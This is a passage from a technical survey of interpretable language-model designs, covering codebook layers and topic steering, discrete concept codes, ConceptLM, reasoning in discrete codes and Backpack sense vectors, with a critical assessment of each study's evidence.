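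The way Tamkin and colleagues counted mentions is a bigger problem. A text counted if it contained a word from a short list, and for video games the list had only one word, "game", so an article about a football game would have counted as mentioning video games. The football list included "player", "trophy" and "league", which appear in articles about many sports. Tamkin and colleagues used the same lists for the unsteered texts, so loose matching cannot explain the whole effect. But the count cannot distinguish a text about video games from one about sport. It also did not measure quality. Tamkin and colleagues say that the children's-story model's output was often incoherent, and they did not measure whether steering made it worse.

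They also argue that codes are easier to steer with than ordinary steering vectors because users do not have to search for the right strength. Results from the two versions of their own method cast doubt on this. A head normally picks eight different codes, so it could never output eight copies of one code by itself. Using eight copies amounts to adding that code at eight times its usual strength, and for songs this raised the result from 32.5 to 85 percent.

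The published results cover eleven topics across the two models. The researchers selected the codes for these topics by hand, so the results do not show how often someone who wanted a particular topic would find a code for it. In the 2023 paper, Tamkin and colleagues steered only topics. In the version published at ICML, they report that they could also steer the gender of pronouns, but they left sentiment, style and reasoning to future work. They compared steered texts only with unsteered ones, so the results show that codes can steer a model but not that they do it better than features found after training. A comparison with sparse autoencoders, which find such features, would have been hard to make at the time, because researchers were developing them for language models in the same months.

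### Later tests and uses

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) has since made a similar comparison for a related design. Mack and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters in which each feed-forward step receives only a sparse sum of feature directions. They compared these with ordinary transformers of about the same loss, to which they added sparse autoencoders after training. In three tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun for a person, they changed features one after another until the model gave a different answer, and this took fewer changes with the built-in features in all three. They also steered free text and had a language model score how well it expressed the intended concept. The best score was about 0.23 for their design and 0.18 for the ordinary model. Their design also lost less fluency as they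 steered harder.

This is encouraging for built-in bottlenecks, but it may not apply to codebooks, because codes are learned and either on or off, while this design uses directions fixed in advance and features with graded strengths. Although the built-in features were better for editing, they scored below those of the sparse autoencoders when a language model tried to describe them.

Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, criticize the codebook study for relying mainly on qualitative judgements of interpretability. The criticism is fair for the language models, where the labels came from reading examples, but less so for the state machine, where the researchers knew the correct labels and measured precision. Ferrao and colleagues tested a different design and did not retrain a codebook model. No independent group appears to have repeated the state-machine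 or topic-steering experiments.

Wu, Dossou and Liu (2024) reuse the method most directly in *CodeUnlearn*, a system for making a translation model forget a topic. It selects codes with a statistical test instead of by hand. They collected sentences about a topic and made a copy of each, replacing the topic words with unrelated ones. They then deleted from the codebook any code that was active significantly more often on the originals than on the copies. They report that the model then did much worse on the topic but kept its performance on unrelated text.

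Comparing matched sentences is a better way to find topic codes than reading examples, because it separates the topic from the rest of the sentence. The test is still not very strict, since Wu and colleagues deleted every code that passed at the 5 percent level, and dozens could pass by chance in a codebook with thousands of active codes.

They also changed the architecture. They argue that codes spread over many attention heads are hard to track because the meaning depends on the combination. The 18 video-game codes in four heads are a mild example. They therefore used a single codebook and placed it after the attention output had joined the residual stream, so that information could not bypass it. *REAL* (2025) and *TRACE* (2026) instead fit codebooks to the activations of a frozen language model. *REAL* does this to find the attention heads worth steering, and *TRACE* to detect and edit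 harmful responses.

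## Other uses of discrete codes: frozen models, prediction targets and reasoning steps

Adding codebook layers changes the model that researchers want to understand. They can avoid this by recording the model's hidden states and fitting a codebook to those, as *REAL* and *TRACE* do. But the model runs without the codes, so a code may represent something that never affects the output. Researchers have also put codes inside language models mainly to improve performance, either as targets for the model to predict or as a shorthand for written reasoning.

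### Codes fitted to a frozen model

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, built CLVQ-VAE, a relative of the VQ-VAE. It replaces each hidden state from layer 8 of a trained model with one of 400 codes, then uses the codes to predict the states at layer 12. The residual stream carries much of the same information from layer to layer, and they hope that codes chosen for this task will capture it without the duplication. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) instead reconstructs the states of only the last layer, again with 400 codes.

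As with a sparse autoencoder, a researcher who wants to test a code has to translate it into an edit of the original state. The model can still use whatever the codes leave out, because it remains in that state. In CLVQ-VAE, information can also bypass the codes because the decoder receives the encoder's output from before quantization. The decoder could therefore predict layer 12 well even if the codes contained little of the relevant information.

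The researchers interpret a code by listing the words whose states it replaced. In a model that sorts news articles, one code covered baseball players and another covered medicines and cancer treatment. Such lists can help explain mistakes. Garg and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on film reviews, and it classified a review as negative although the review praised an actor's impression of Marlon Brando. The relevant code also covered "fake", "parody" and "ripped", which suggests that the model treated imitation as a sign of a negative review.

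Garg and colleagues tested whether people could guess the model's classification of a review from these words. Fourteen people looked at word clouds for 19 reviews, without seeing the reviews. They were right 78 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for word clouds from an older clustering method and about 50 percent for random guessing. The sample of reviews is very small, but it included both correct and incorrect classifications, so people could not do well just by recognizing good and bad reviews.

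Yu and colleagues instead asked three language models to rank explanations. Those based on their codes ranked first in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The judges received the text, the prediction and the words or sentences belonging to each concept, but no information about the internal computation of the model being explained. They could therefore assess whether an explanation was plausible, but not whether it was faithful to that computation.

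To test faithfulness, the researchers removed a code's direction from the state that represents the whole text. If $h$ is the state and $v$ the vector for the code, the edited state is

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

In Garg and colleagues' experiment on film reviews, this edit cut RoBERTa's accuracy from 76 to 8 percent and that of BERT, a similar model, from 82 to 67 percent. Removing a random direction instead left RoBERTa at 73 percent and BERT at 82 percent.

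These results are weaker than they look. Garg and colleagues measured accuracy with a small separate classifier trained on the layer 8 states, and did not pass the edited states through the rest of the model. The test therefore shows that the codes contain information about the classification, but not that RoBERTa uses it. The 8 percent accuracy is also strange for a task with two classes, where a classifier with no information would score about 50 percent. The edit must have reversed most of the classifier's answers, which is more than erasing a concept should do. A random direction is also too weak a comparison. In a space of 768 dimensions, it accounts on average for 1/768 of a state's squared length, whereas a code resembles real hidden states and can account for much more. Removing the code for an unrelated concept would have been a better control.

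Yu and colleagues improved on this by measuring the change in the model's own confidence. Removing their codes changed confidence the most in 7 of the 12 combinations, though often by a small margin. For RoBERTa on news articles, the change was 0.726, compared with 0.718 and 0.722 for two clustering methods. The clearest advantage was lower memory use. With 500,000 hidden states, their method needed 2.5 gigabytes and k-means needed 17.5, with similar running times. Hierarchical clustering, which compares every pair of states, needed 229 gigabytes for 200,000 states and failed beyond that.

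Yu and colleagues also compared codes with sparse autoencoder features. On film reviews, removing a code changed confidence by 0.296, while removing the direction associated with the strongest feature changed it by only 0.058. But they had fitted the codes to each dataset, while the sparse autoencoders were general-purpose. The result also depended on how they edited the features. On toxic comments, switching off the five strongest features had a slightly larger effect than removing a code (0.327 against 0.304). All these experiments were on classification, so they provide little evidence about what codes could reveal when a model writes text.

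A small forum study, *Can quantised autoencoders find and interpret circuits in language models?*, tried to use codes to trace a computation through the layers of GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. The author recorded the model's state in each layer at the last word of 1,000 sentences, half of which followed this pattern, and assigned each state one code. The author then used a decision tree, which classifies examples by a series of simple tests, to identify from the codes which sentences followed the pattern.

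At first the other half consisted of random sentences from the internet. Two levels of questions were enough for 93 percent accuracy, but the decisive code apparently meant only that a name should come next. The author then used sentences in which a third person gives the drink, so that neither of the first two names is ruled out. The tree still reached 89 percent with just 32 codes. The author worked backwards through the codes and picked out six attention layers, all of which contained heads from the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand for this task.

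The post estimates the probability of such a match by chance at about 0.02 percent, assuming the search was equally likely to pick feed-forward layers. If the search favoured attention layers, the probability would be about 3 percent. The same kind of search on the original hidden states matched the known circuit less well, which is some evidence that the codes helped. To check that the layers mattered, the author transplanted whole attention outputs between runs of the model, but had not yet found a way to isolate a single code. A commenter asked for simpler baselines and tests on different kinds of sentences, which the study lacked.

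### Codes as a prediction target

In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model improves if it also has to predict something larger than a token. Their model, ConceptLM, averages the hidden states of every four tokens into one vector, which they call a concept, and predicts the next concept to help it predict the tokens. It splits each concept into as many segments as it has attention heads and learns a codebook of 64 codes for each segment.

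ConceptLM's codes constrain the model only loosely. For each segment, the model computes a weight for every code and uses the weighted sum instead of choosing one code. It picks the nearest code only to train the codebooks. The prediction target is also the averaged vector rather than its codes. The model then adds the predicted concept to the ordinary hidden states, which pass to the later layers with all their other information.

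A concept doesn't have to be abstract either. The 12 segments allow $64^{12}$, or about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$, combinations of codes, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows only $6.25 \times 10^{18}$ sequences of four tokens. Liu and colleagues make this comparison to show that the codes have enough capacity, but that capacity also means a combination of codes could identify the exact four tokens.

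The table gives their results for GPT-2 models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Perplexity is measured on web text similar to the training data, and accuracy is the average over nine tasks.

| Model | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 14.99 | 43.9 |
| GPT-2 with two extra layers | 14.94 | 43.5 |
| ContextLM | 14.60 | 45.0 |
| ConceptLM | 14.40 | 45.1 |

ConceptLM clearly beat an ordinary model of the same size, but ContextLM, an earlier model that also works with groups of tokens but has no codebook, achieved most of that gain. When the two methods were compared on a smaller model trained on far more text, ContextLM had slightly lower perplexity on text like the training data, 8.67 against ConceptLM's 8.70. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from predicting ahead in groups and a little from the codes.

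The gain nearly disappeared when Liu and colleagues added the method to Llama 3.1, an already trained model with 8 billion parameters. After further training, the modified model averaged 47.6 percent on four benchmarks, compared with 47.5 percent for the original model after the same training. The modified model trained 11 percent faster than a version with two extra ordinary layers, because its concept layers process one vector for every four tokens.

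Nobody appears to have interpreted ConceptLM's codes. Liu and colleagues report that nearly all of them are in use, but they do not label any or test how changing one affects the text.

### Codes as reasoning steps

Language models solve hard problems better if they first write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, but this can take hundreds of tokens. Some systems save tokens by passing hidden states instead of words from one step to the next, which makes the reasoning unreadable. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models to reason in codes that a separate network can translate back into text.

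The system first renders written solutions to mathematics problems as images. An encoder from DeepSeek-OCR2, a model for reading documents, compresses each image into a short series of vectors, at most 256 for 2,048 tokens of text. The system replaces each vector with the nearest of 10,000 codes, and a decoder learns to recover the text from the codes. Each code then becomes a new token in the language model's vocabulary. The language model learns to write a few codes before its answer, first by imitating the encoded solutions and then through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

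*Token Assorted* (2025) had already used a codebook for reasoning when Chang and colleagues called this the first discrete method of its kind. *Token Assorted* replaced the beginning of a written solution with codes, one for every 16 tokens, and left the rest as text. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) uses reserved tokens instead of quantizing encoded text. These tokens start without any meaning and acquire one as the model learns to reason with them.

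The table compares Chang and colleagues' codes with written reasoning in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | No reasoning | Codes | Written reasoning | Average number of codes | Average tokens of written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27.4 | 62.2 | 83.1 | 6.5 | 120 |
| GSM-Hard | 9.2 | 19.3 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 189 |
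| SVAMP | 69.4 | 72.3 | 82.9 | 3.8 | 54 |
| MultiArith | 86.3 | 97.8 | 98.5 | 4.3 | 58 |

All four tests are arithmetic word problems. The codes made the reasoning 13 to 27 times shorter and barely reduced accuracy on the easiest test. They did worst on GSM-Hard, which uses the GSM8K problems with larger numbers.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 54.0 percent with about 30 codes and 69.4 percent with about 311 tokens of written reasoning. A 2-billion-parameter model scored 34.0 percent with codes and 29.2 percent with written reasoning, but only the version with codes had gone through reinforcement learning. Before that step, the version with codes scored 29.4 percent.

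At 13.3 bits per code, the 6.5 codes in an average GSM8K solution carry at most about 86 bits. A single seven-digit number can take up 23 bits, so the codes have little room for names and exact figures. The language model can get these from the question, but the decoder receives only the codes and has to fill in the rest. This may be why its translations contain many odd details. In one, Eliza becomes Ethan and her overtime pay becomes "extra comic pays", although the arithmetic is largely right. In another, each person's 45 slices of pizza become 45 people at a party.

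Other errors are harder to dismiss. In one problem, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and bears 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each, and the model must work out how soon the tree will earn money. The decoded reasoning multiplies the cost of planting by the price of a lemon to get $135 and omits the number of lemons. The model still gives the correct answer, one year. Chang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the decoding and conclude that the codes reliably represent the underlying calculation. But the example is equally consistent with the model working out the answer from the question and making little use of its codes.

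The training may also make the decoded text look better than it should. During reinforcement learning, the model gets an extra reward if another language model can reach the right answer from the question and the decoded text. But that second model can sometimes solve the problem from the question alone, and then the reward doesn't show whether the decoded text is faithful.

Chang and colleagues intervened on the codes only by cutting the sequence short. Stopping after four codes lowered average accuracy on the four arithmetic tests from 63.2 to 50.8 percent. The model evidently needs to finish its codes, though some of the drop may come from interrupting it in a way that never happened in training. This result does not show whether the decoder interprets a particular code correctly. Chang and colleagues could have tested that by replacing some codes with codes from another problem and checking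 whether the answer changed to match the new decoded text.

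## How a Backpack model builds a prediction from sense vectors

A codebook layer makes individual updates to the hidden state readable, but those updates still pass through many later layers before they affect the prediction. *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) instead constrains the final hidden state, from which the model computes its logits. In a Backpack, this state must be a weighted sum of vectors belonging to the words in the text, and each word has the same vectors in every context. An ordinary transformer computes the weights from the text.

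### Sense vectors

Each token has $k$ fixed vectors, called sense vectors, and most of Hewitt and colleagues' models use 16. The vectors capture different aspects of what the token implies about the text that follows it. Despite their name, they aren't trained to match dictionary senses, such as the money and river senses of "bank".

The largest model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses vectors of 768 numbers. Storing 16 vectors for every token would take about 618 million numbers, five times the size of the transformer that computes the weights. Hewitt and colleagues therefore generate the vectors with a feed-forward network that all words share. If $e_x$ is the embedding of word $x$, then

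$$\big(C(x)_1, \dots, C(x)_k\big) = \text{FF}(e_x)$$

The network, which has about 46 million parameters, expands the 768 numbers of the embedding into 12,288 and splits these into 16 vectors. Its only input is the word's embedding, so a word gets the same 16 vectors whatever its position or neighbours. After training, a user can compute the vectors for every word and look them up in a table.

### Contextualization weights

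The transformer produces a hidden state $h_i$ for each position in the usual way, but the model does not compute logits from these states. It uses them only to calculate the contextualization weights, in a step much like attention. For each sense $\ell$, one matrix turns each state $h_i$ into a short vector $q_{\ell i}$, and another turns it into a short vector $k_{\ell i}$. In the largest model, these vectors have 48 numbers. When the model predicts the word after position $i$, sense $\ell$ of word $j$ gets the weight

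$$\alpha_{\ell ij} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_{\ell i}\cdot k_{\ell j}/\sqrt{48}\big)}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp\!\big(q_{\ell i}\cdot k_{\ell m}/\sqrt{48}\big)}$$

For each sense, the weights are non-negative and sum to one over the words read so far, as in ordinary attention. A model with 16 senses therefore has 16 sets of weights.

This means the model can never switch a sense off. If the text so far is a single word, all 16 of its vectors have a weight of exactly 1. In a longer text, the model can make an unhelpful sense nearly harmless by putting that sense's weight on a word whose vector for it has little effect on the prediction.

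The final state is the weighted sum of all the sense vectors of all the words so far:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i}\,\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell ij}\, C(x_j)_\ell$$

For a text of 512 tokens, the longest these models can read, this is a sum of 8,192 vectors.

### A fixed score times a weight

Backpacks use the embedding matrix again as the unembedding matrix. The logit for a candidate word $w$ is thus the dot product of its embedding with the final state, and because a dot product is linear, it splits into one term per sense vector:

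$$\text{logit}_i(w) = e_w \cdot o_i = \sum_{j \le i}\,\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell ij}\,\big(e_w \cdot C(x_j)_\ell\big)$$

The number in brackets is a sense vector's score for $w$. It depends only on the word $x_j$, the sense number and the candidate $w$. Each sense vector therefore contributes a fixed score multiplied by a weight that depends on the context. Sun and Hewitt (2023), in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, describe the scores as the meaning of a sense and the weight as its importance.

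An ordinary transformer's final state also splits into parts, but layers produce these parts after mixing information from the whole text, so knowing a part's effect in one text is little help in predicting its effect in another.

Suppose a text has two words, each with two sense vectors, and we want the logit for "he".

| Sense vector | Score for "he" | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word, sense 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
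| Second word, sense 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0 |
| First word, sense 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Second word, sense 2 | −1 | 0.60 | −0.6 |

The weights sum to one within each sense, and the contributions add up to a logit of 2.8. If we halve the first vector in the table, its score falls from 4 to 2 and its contribution from 3 to 1.5. Nothing else in the table changes, so the logit falls by exactly 1.5, to 1.3. In another text, where the same vector has a weight of 0.1, halving it would lower the logit by 0.2.

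The direction of the effect is also predictable. The vector's score for "he" is positive and its weight is never negative, so the vector can only raise the logit for "he", though the increase may be large or close to zero.

To keep this property, the model must leave out the normalization that ordinary transformers apply just before the unembedding. Otherwise, halving one vector would change the standard deviation that the whole sum is divided by, and so change every other contribution. In Stanford NLP's *Source code for pyvene.models.backpack_gpt2.modelings_backpack_gpt2*, an implementation of the model, the plain sum goes directly into the output matrix. Sun and Hewitt found their Backpacks less stable to train than ordinary transformers, and report that without normalization a batch of poor-quality text could change the sense vectors dramatically.

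### What the guarantee covers

The contributions add up exactly to the logit. Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, checked this on the model that Hewitt and colleagues released and found a relative error of 0.0000004, which comes from rounding. They also trained their own Backpacks and, at 300 places in a text, removed the sense vectors with the largest contributions one at a time. The logit changed by the predicted amount every time, to numerical precision. When they added a small non-linear network after the sum, the predicted change was typically wrong by more than 40 percent.

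The guarantee applies to logits, and therefore to the odds between two words, but not to the probability of a single word. In the example, halving the vector reduces the odds of "he" by a factor of $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, against any word with a score of zero under that vector. The probability of "he" also depends on how the scores of the other words change, since every sense vector has a score for all 50,257 tokens. For the same reason, a list of a vector's ten highest-scoring words shows only a small part of the vector's effect.

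The effect of an edit is exactly predictable only if the weights stay the same. Editing a sense vector doesn't change them directly, because the transformer that computes them doesn't take sense vectors as input. Editing a word's embedding, which is an input to the transformer, or replacing a word in the text usually changes the weights. During generation, editing a sense vector can also change them indirectly. If the edit leads the model to write a different word, that word becomes part of the input, and the weights for all later predictions may change.

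The guarantee also doesn't explain why a weight has its value, since the transformer that sets it is as opaque as any other. *Interpretability and Controllability of Backpack LMs*, a student project by Chen and Kim that Hewitt supervised, gives an example. In "the authors laugh and smile", the last verb is plural because "authors" is plural, but the sense vectors that contributed most to the choice between "smile" and "smiles" belonged to "the". Those vectors are the same in "the author laughs and smiles", so any information about number that reaches the prediction through "the" must be in the weights. The breakdown of the logit is exact, but a reader who took it as an explanation of the grammar would wrongly attribute the plural verb to "the" instead of "authors".

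Hewitt and colleagues doubt that any architecture, including the Backpack, is inherently interpretable. They claim only that the Backpack's structure gives people tools with predictable effects, and that the usefulness of these tools depends on how well the sense vectors happen to specialize.

### Word2vec and attention as special cases

Two older designs are simple Backpacks. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) introduced one of them, the bag-of-words version of word2vec, a method for learning word vectors. It predicts a missing word by averaging the vectors of the surrounding words and applying a linear classifier to the average. This is a Backpack with one sense per word and equal weights. The best version used four words on each side, so each word has a weight of 1/8. The weights don't depend on word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have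 the same average. Hewitt and colleagues chose the name "Backpack" because a backpack is like a bag but more orderly.

A single attention layer that reads the embeddings directly is also a Backpack. Each head multiplies a word's embedding by two fixed matrices, $V^{(\ell)}$ and $O^{(\ell)}$, and adds up the results using its attention weights. The product depends only on the word, so we can treat it as a sense vector, with one sense per head:

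$$C(x)_\ell = O^{(\ell)} V^{(\ell)} e_x$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, had already pointed out that once a head has set an earlier word's attention weight, that word's effect on the output depends only on the word itself. The one-layer models they studied also pass the current word's embedding straight to the output. This embedding can be treated as one more sense, with all of its weight always on the current word.

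Stacking attention layers preserves this form if we ignore normalization, because each route through the heads counts as another sense. Two layers of 12 heads would have 169 routes, including those that skip one or both layers. The feed-forward steps of an ordinary transformer do not preserve the form, because they apply a non-linear function to states that already mix several words. When Skianis and colleagues tried to reconstruct a trained transformer's output from its attention heads alone, the error was 85 percent as large as the output. A Backpack keeps the feed-forward steps but uses them only to calculate weights and to generate each word's sense vectors from its own embedding.

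### Why words need several senses

With only one vector per word, context could change how much "bank" affected the prediction, but not which words it favoured. If the vector gave "loan" a higher score than "river", then "bank" would push the prediction towards "loan" even in a story about fishing. With several vectors per word, the model can weight each sense separately, putting more weight on "bank" for one sense and on other words for another. Hewitt and colleagues found that perplexity fell from 38.6 with one sense to 26.0 with 16.

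Having several senses per word also lets the model subtract. If two words have one vector each, $u$ and $v$, the output must lie on the line segment between $u$ and $v$, because the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The model cannot produce $1.5u - 0.5v$, which lies beyond $u$ on the side away from $v$. If the first word instead has the sense vectors $1.5u$ and $-0.5u$, and the second has $1.5v$ and $-0.5v$, the first word on its own still gives $1.5u - 0.5u = u$. With both words present, the model can put all of sense 1's weight on the first word and all of sense 2's on the second, which gives $1.5u - 0.5v$.

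Skianis and colleagues trained small Backpacks on an artificial task that required such outputs. With one sense, the squared error was 0.275. With two senses, training failed to find the solution and the error stayed the same. The error fell to 0.092 with four senses, 0.028 with eight and 0.002 with 16.

In trained models, a given sense number tends to have a similar role for many words. Sense 3, for example, often favours whatever commonly follows the word. Hewitt and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. First, the network that generates the sense vectors uses the same parameters to produce sense 3 for every word, so it is likely to extract similar information each time. Second, the matrices that calculate the weights for sense 3 are the same for all words. If they tend to put most of the weight on the latest word, for instance, sense 3 of every word is a good place for information that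 helps predict the next word.

The numbering of the senses is arbitrary. Swapping senses 3 and 5 throughout the model would not change its predictions, so the sense that plays a given role may well have a different number in another training run.

### Can a sum of fixed vectors express enough?

Gao and colleagues object that adding fixed vectors may not be enough when meanings combine in non-linear ways, as in "hot dog", which does not mean a dog that is hot. A Backpack cannot create a new vector for this phrase, but one of the existing vectors for "dog" could already make "bun" and "mustard" more likely, and the transformer could learn to give that vector a large weight only after "hot". The vectors stay fixed, but their weights can depend on the text in any non-linear way the transformer can learn.

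Hewitt and colleagues say they are often asked about negation, and they give much the same answer. If the text so far contains the necessary building blocks, a network that recognizes the negation can shift the weights accordingly. They don't know whether Backpacks are as expressive as transformers. But they argue that if there are at least as many linearly independent sense vectors as dimensions in the final state, a sufficiently complex weight network could use them as an arbitrary basis and combine them into whatever final state is needed.

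That argument is too optimistic for short texts, because the model can use only the vectors of words it has already read. Ten different words have at most 160 sense vectors, so the final state must lie in a subspace of at most 160 dimensions within the full 768. A text needs at least 48 different words to supply 768 vectors. Even then, the final state can reach only a limited region of the space, because the weights are non-negative and have a fixed total. These limits don't show how much the restriction matters for real text.

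Chinese is a good test for Backpacks because the meanings of many words are hard to guess from their characters. The word for "computer", for example, combines the characters for "electric" and "brain". Sun and Hewitt trained Backpacks that treated each character as a token, so the sense vectors belonged to characters rather than whole words. Their larger Backpack had slightly worse perplexity than an ordinary transformer (9.18 against 8.87), but their smaller one did better than its counterpart (16.25 against 16.66). Both Backpacks had more parameters than the transformers. Still, adding character vectors evidently works for many words whose meanings are not obvious from the characters.

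In *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, Cruz and Aji (2026) tried to turn a finished 360-million-parameter transformer into a Backpack, and its perplexity rose from 25.1 to between 196 and 357, depending on the method. They attribute this to the geometry of the hidden states. They treat the final state as a mixture of 32 vectors, one per sense, whereas capturing 95 percent of the variance in the original model's states takes 287 dimensions.

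They acknowledge that this doesn't prove conversion is impossible, and the comparison is less informative than it seems. The 32 vectors change with the text, so across many texts their mixtures can cover far more than 32 dimensions. The formula in their paper also makes the weights sum to one across senses, whereas Hewitt and colleagues' weights sum to one across words. The experiment is good evidence that converting a finished model is difficult, but weaker evidence about models trained as Backpacks from the start, since Hewitt and colleagues' largest Backpack roughly matched the perplexity of the transformer design it used for its weights.

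Skianis and colleagues tested the two restrictions, non-negative weights and a linear output, separately. To allow negative weights, they calculated two sets of weights for each sense and subtracted a multiple of one from the other. In models with about 70 million parameters, this lowered perplexity from 24.60 to 23.52. In a sentence about finance, the vector of "bank" that favoured river words had a weight of −0.50, so it lowered those words' scores. The contributions still add up exactly, but a vector that favours "river" in one text can count against it in another. A list of the words a vector favours no longer shows whether it will raise or lower their scores.

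Adding the small non-linear network described above, as a test of the linear output, lowered perplexity by 0.63 with ordinary weights and by 0.43 when negative weights were allowed. Each drop was only about 18 percent of the gap between the Backpack and an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters. This is the most direct evidence that a linear output does little harm to prediction, although the models were small and an average over Wikipedia articles could hide failures on rarer constructions.

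## What sense vectors encode, and edits made through them

A sense vector gives every candidate word a fixed score, so researchers can interpret the vector by multiplying it by the embedding matrix and sorting the vocabulary by the resulting scores. Hewitt and colleagues did this for their largest Backpack, which has 170 million parameters and 16 sense vectors per word. The table lists the usual roles of four sense numbers.

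| Sense | Role | High-scoring words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | What comes next | "pizza": cutter, tracker; "interest": rate, groups |
| 7 | Associations of names | "Apple": macOS, iCloud, Siri; "Messi": Argentina, Barcelona |
| 12 | Related words | "tasty": culinary, delicious; "quickly": quick, fast |
| 14 | Objects of verbs, nouns that complete a phrase | "build": bridges, wall, rapport; "importance": wellbeing, teamwork |

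Hewitt and colleagues chose the labels after reading the lists, and they don't report how many senses or words have a clear role. Some lists are partly noise. Sense 9 of "science" favours "religion", but also "hydra" and "nec". The same sense number can also have different roles for different words. Sense 10 favours "settled" for "science" but pronouns for many professions.

Sense vectors also do not always separate a word's dictionary meanings. In a 70-million-parameter Backpack that Skianis and colleagues trained, the two vectors most specific to "rock" both mixed geology ("shale", "bedrock") with music ("punk"). In their version with negative weights, one vector covered minerals and another music.

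### Word similarity

Hewitt and colleagues tested the vectors more systematically on four collections of word pairs that people had rated for similarity or relatedness. For a given sense, they computed the cosine similarity between the two words' vectors and correlated it with the human ratings. They also tried using the lowest similarity across all 16 senses, reasoning that very similar words should be alike in every sense. A correlation of 1 would mean the vectors ranked the pairs exactly as people did.

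| Vectors | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | RG-65 | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, sense 12 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| Backpack, sense 14 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.591 | 0.655 |
| Backpack, lowest of 16 senses | 0.540 | 0.471 | 0.653 | 0.607 |
| Ordinary transformer, 124 million parameters | 0.478 | 0.363 | 0.634 | 0.681 |
| GPT-J-6B, 6 billion parameters | 0.492 | 0.374 | 0.766 | 0.673 |
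| Best specialized method, one vector per word | 0.554 | 0.473 | 0.835 | 0.764 |
| Best specialized method, several vectors per word | 0.605 | 0.528 | – | 0.807 |

Sense 12 beat GPT-J-6B on three of the four tests and came close to the specialized methods on some. Sense 14, which often lists the objects of verbs, scored highest of the three Backpack measures on SimVerb-3500, which tests verbs.

The comparison with GPT-J-6B is less impressive than the difference in size suggests, because it uses only that model's word embeddings, and most of what the model has learned about words is probably in its layers. The 124-million-parameter transformer, which had the same training data, is the fairer comparison, and sense 12 beat its embeddings on all four tests. Skianis and colleagues repeated the tests on the released Backpack and found the same pattern, with scores 0.02 to 0.07 higher.

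### Steering the topic

To steer a Backpack towards a topic, Hewitt and colleagues strengthened the sense vectors most associated with it. They ranked all 804,112 sense vectors for each topic. For "arts and culture", they added each vector's scores for "arts" and "culture", then divided the sum by the vector's highest score for any word. At the strongest setting, they multiplied the contributions of the top 40 percent by 3 or 3.3, and reduced the multipliers towards 1 as the topic appeared in the text.

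They compared this with PPLM, a much slower method that steers an ordinary transformer with gradients during generation. Each model wrote 500 texts on each of 17 topics at each setting. A text counted as a success if a classifier gave the intended topic a probability above 50 percent. They also computed MAUVE, which measures how closely generated texts resemble human writing, with 1 as the best score.

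| Model and steering | On topic (%) | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack, none | 7.4 | 0.92 |
| Backpack, medium | 24.3 | 0.90 |
| Backpack, strongest | 35.3 | 0.83 |
| Transformer, none | 6.8 | 0.95 |
| Transformer, PPLM, weaker | 23.9 | 0.81 |
| Transformer, PPLM, stronger | 37.7 | 0.41 |
| Transformer, PPLM, strongest | 40.8 | 0.25 |

At similar success rates, the Backpack's texts stayed much closer to human writing than PPLM's did. They also relied less on repeating the topic words, which made up 3.5 percent of the Backpack's text at its strongest setting and 12.3 percent of PPLM's text at 37.7 percent success.

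Even so, the strongest setting missed the topic almost two-thirds of the time. The result also depends on a single classifier built for tweets. And a good MAUVE score doesn't mean the texts make sense. For example, one Backpack sample on arts and culture includes the words "used to be creative and make music but it feels like I'm 40".

This edit is also far less targeted than switching on a few codes in a codebook model, because it strengthens about 320,000 vectors at once.

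### Reducing gender bias

Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many profession nouns encodes a gender stereotype. For "nurse", it raises the score of "She" and lowers those of "he" and "himself". For "developer", it lowers the scores of "she" and "her". To test the effect of shrinking this sense, they used 40 professions in 13 sentence openings, such as "My CEO said that". For each opening, they divided the probability of the more likely pronoun, "he" or "she", by that of the other. An unbiased model would have an average ratio of 1.

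| Model | Edit | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 7.02 |
| Transformer | Gender direction removed from the noun's embedding | 6.72 |
| Backpack | None | 4.34 |
| Backpack | Sense 10 removed | 2.88 |
| Backpack | Sense 10 reduced by the best amount for each noun | 2.16 |

Hewitt and colleagues found the best amounts on a separate set of five openings. The ratio fell by 34 and 50 percent in the two Backpack results. They report these as reductions of 44 and 65 percent, which are percentages of the excess over 1. More than half of the difference between the original transformer and the best Backpack existed before any edit, and they have no strong hypothesis about why.

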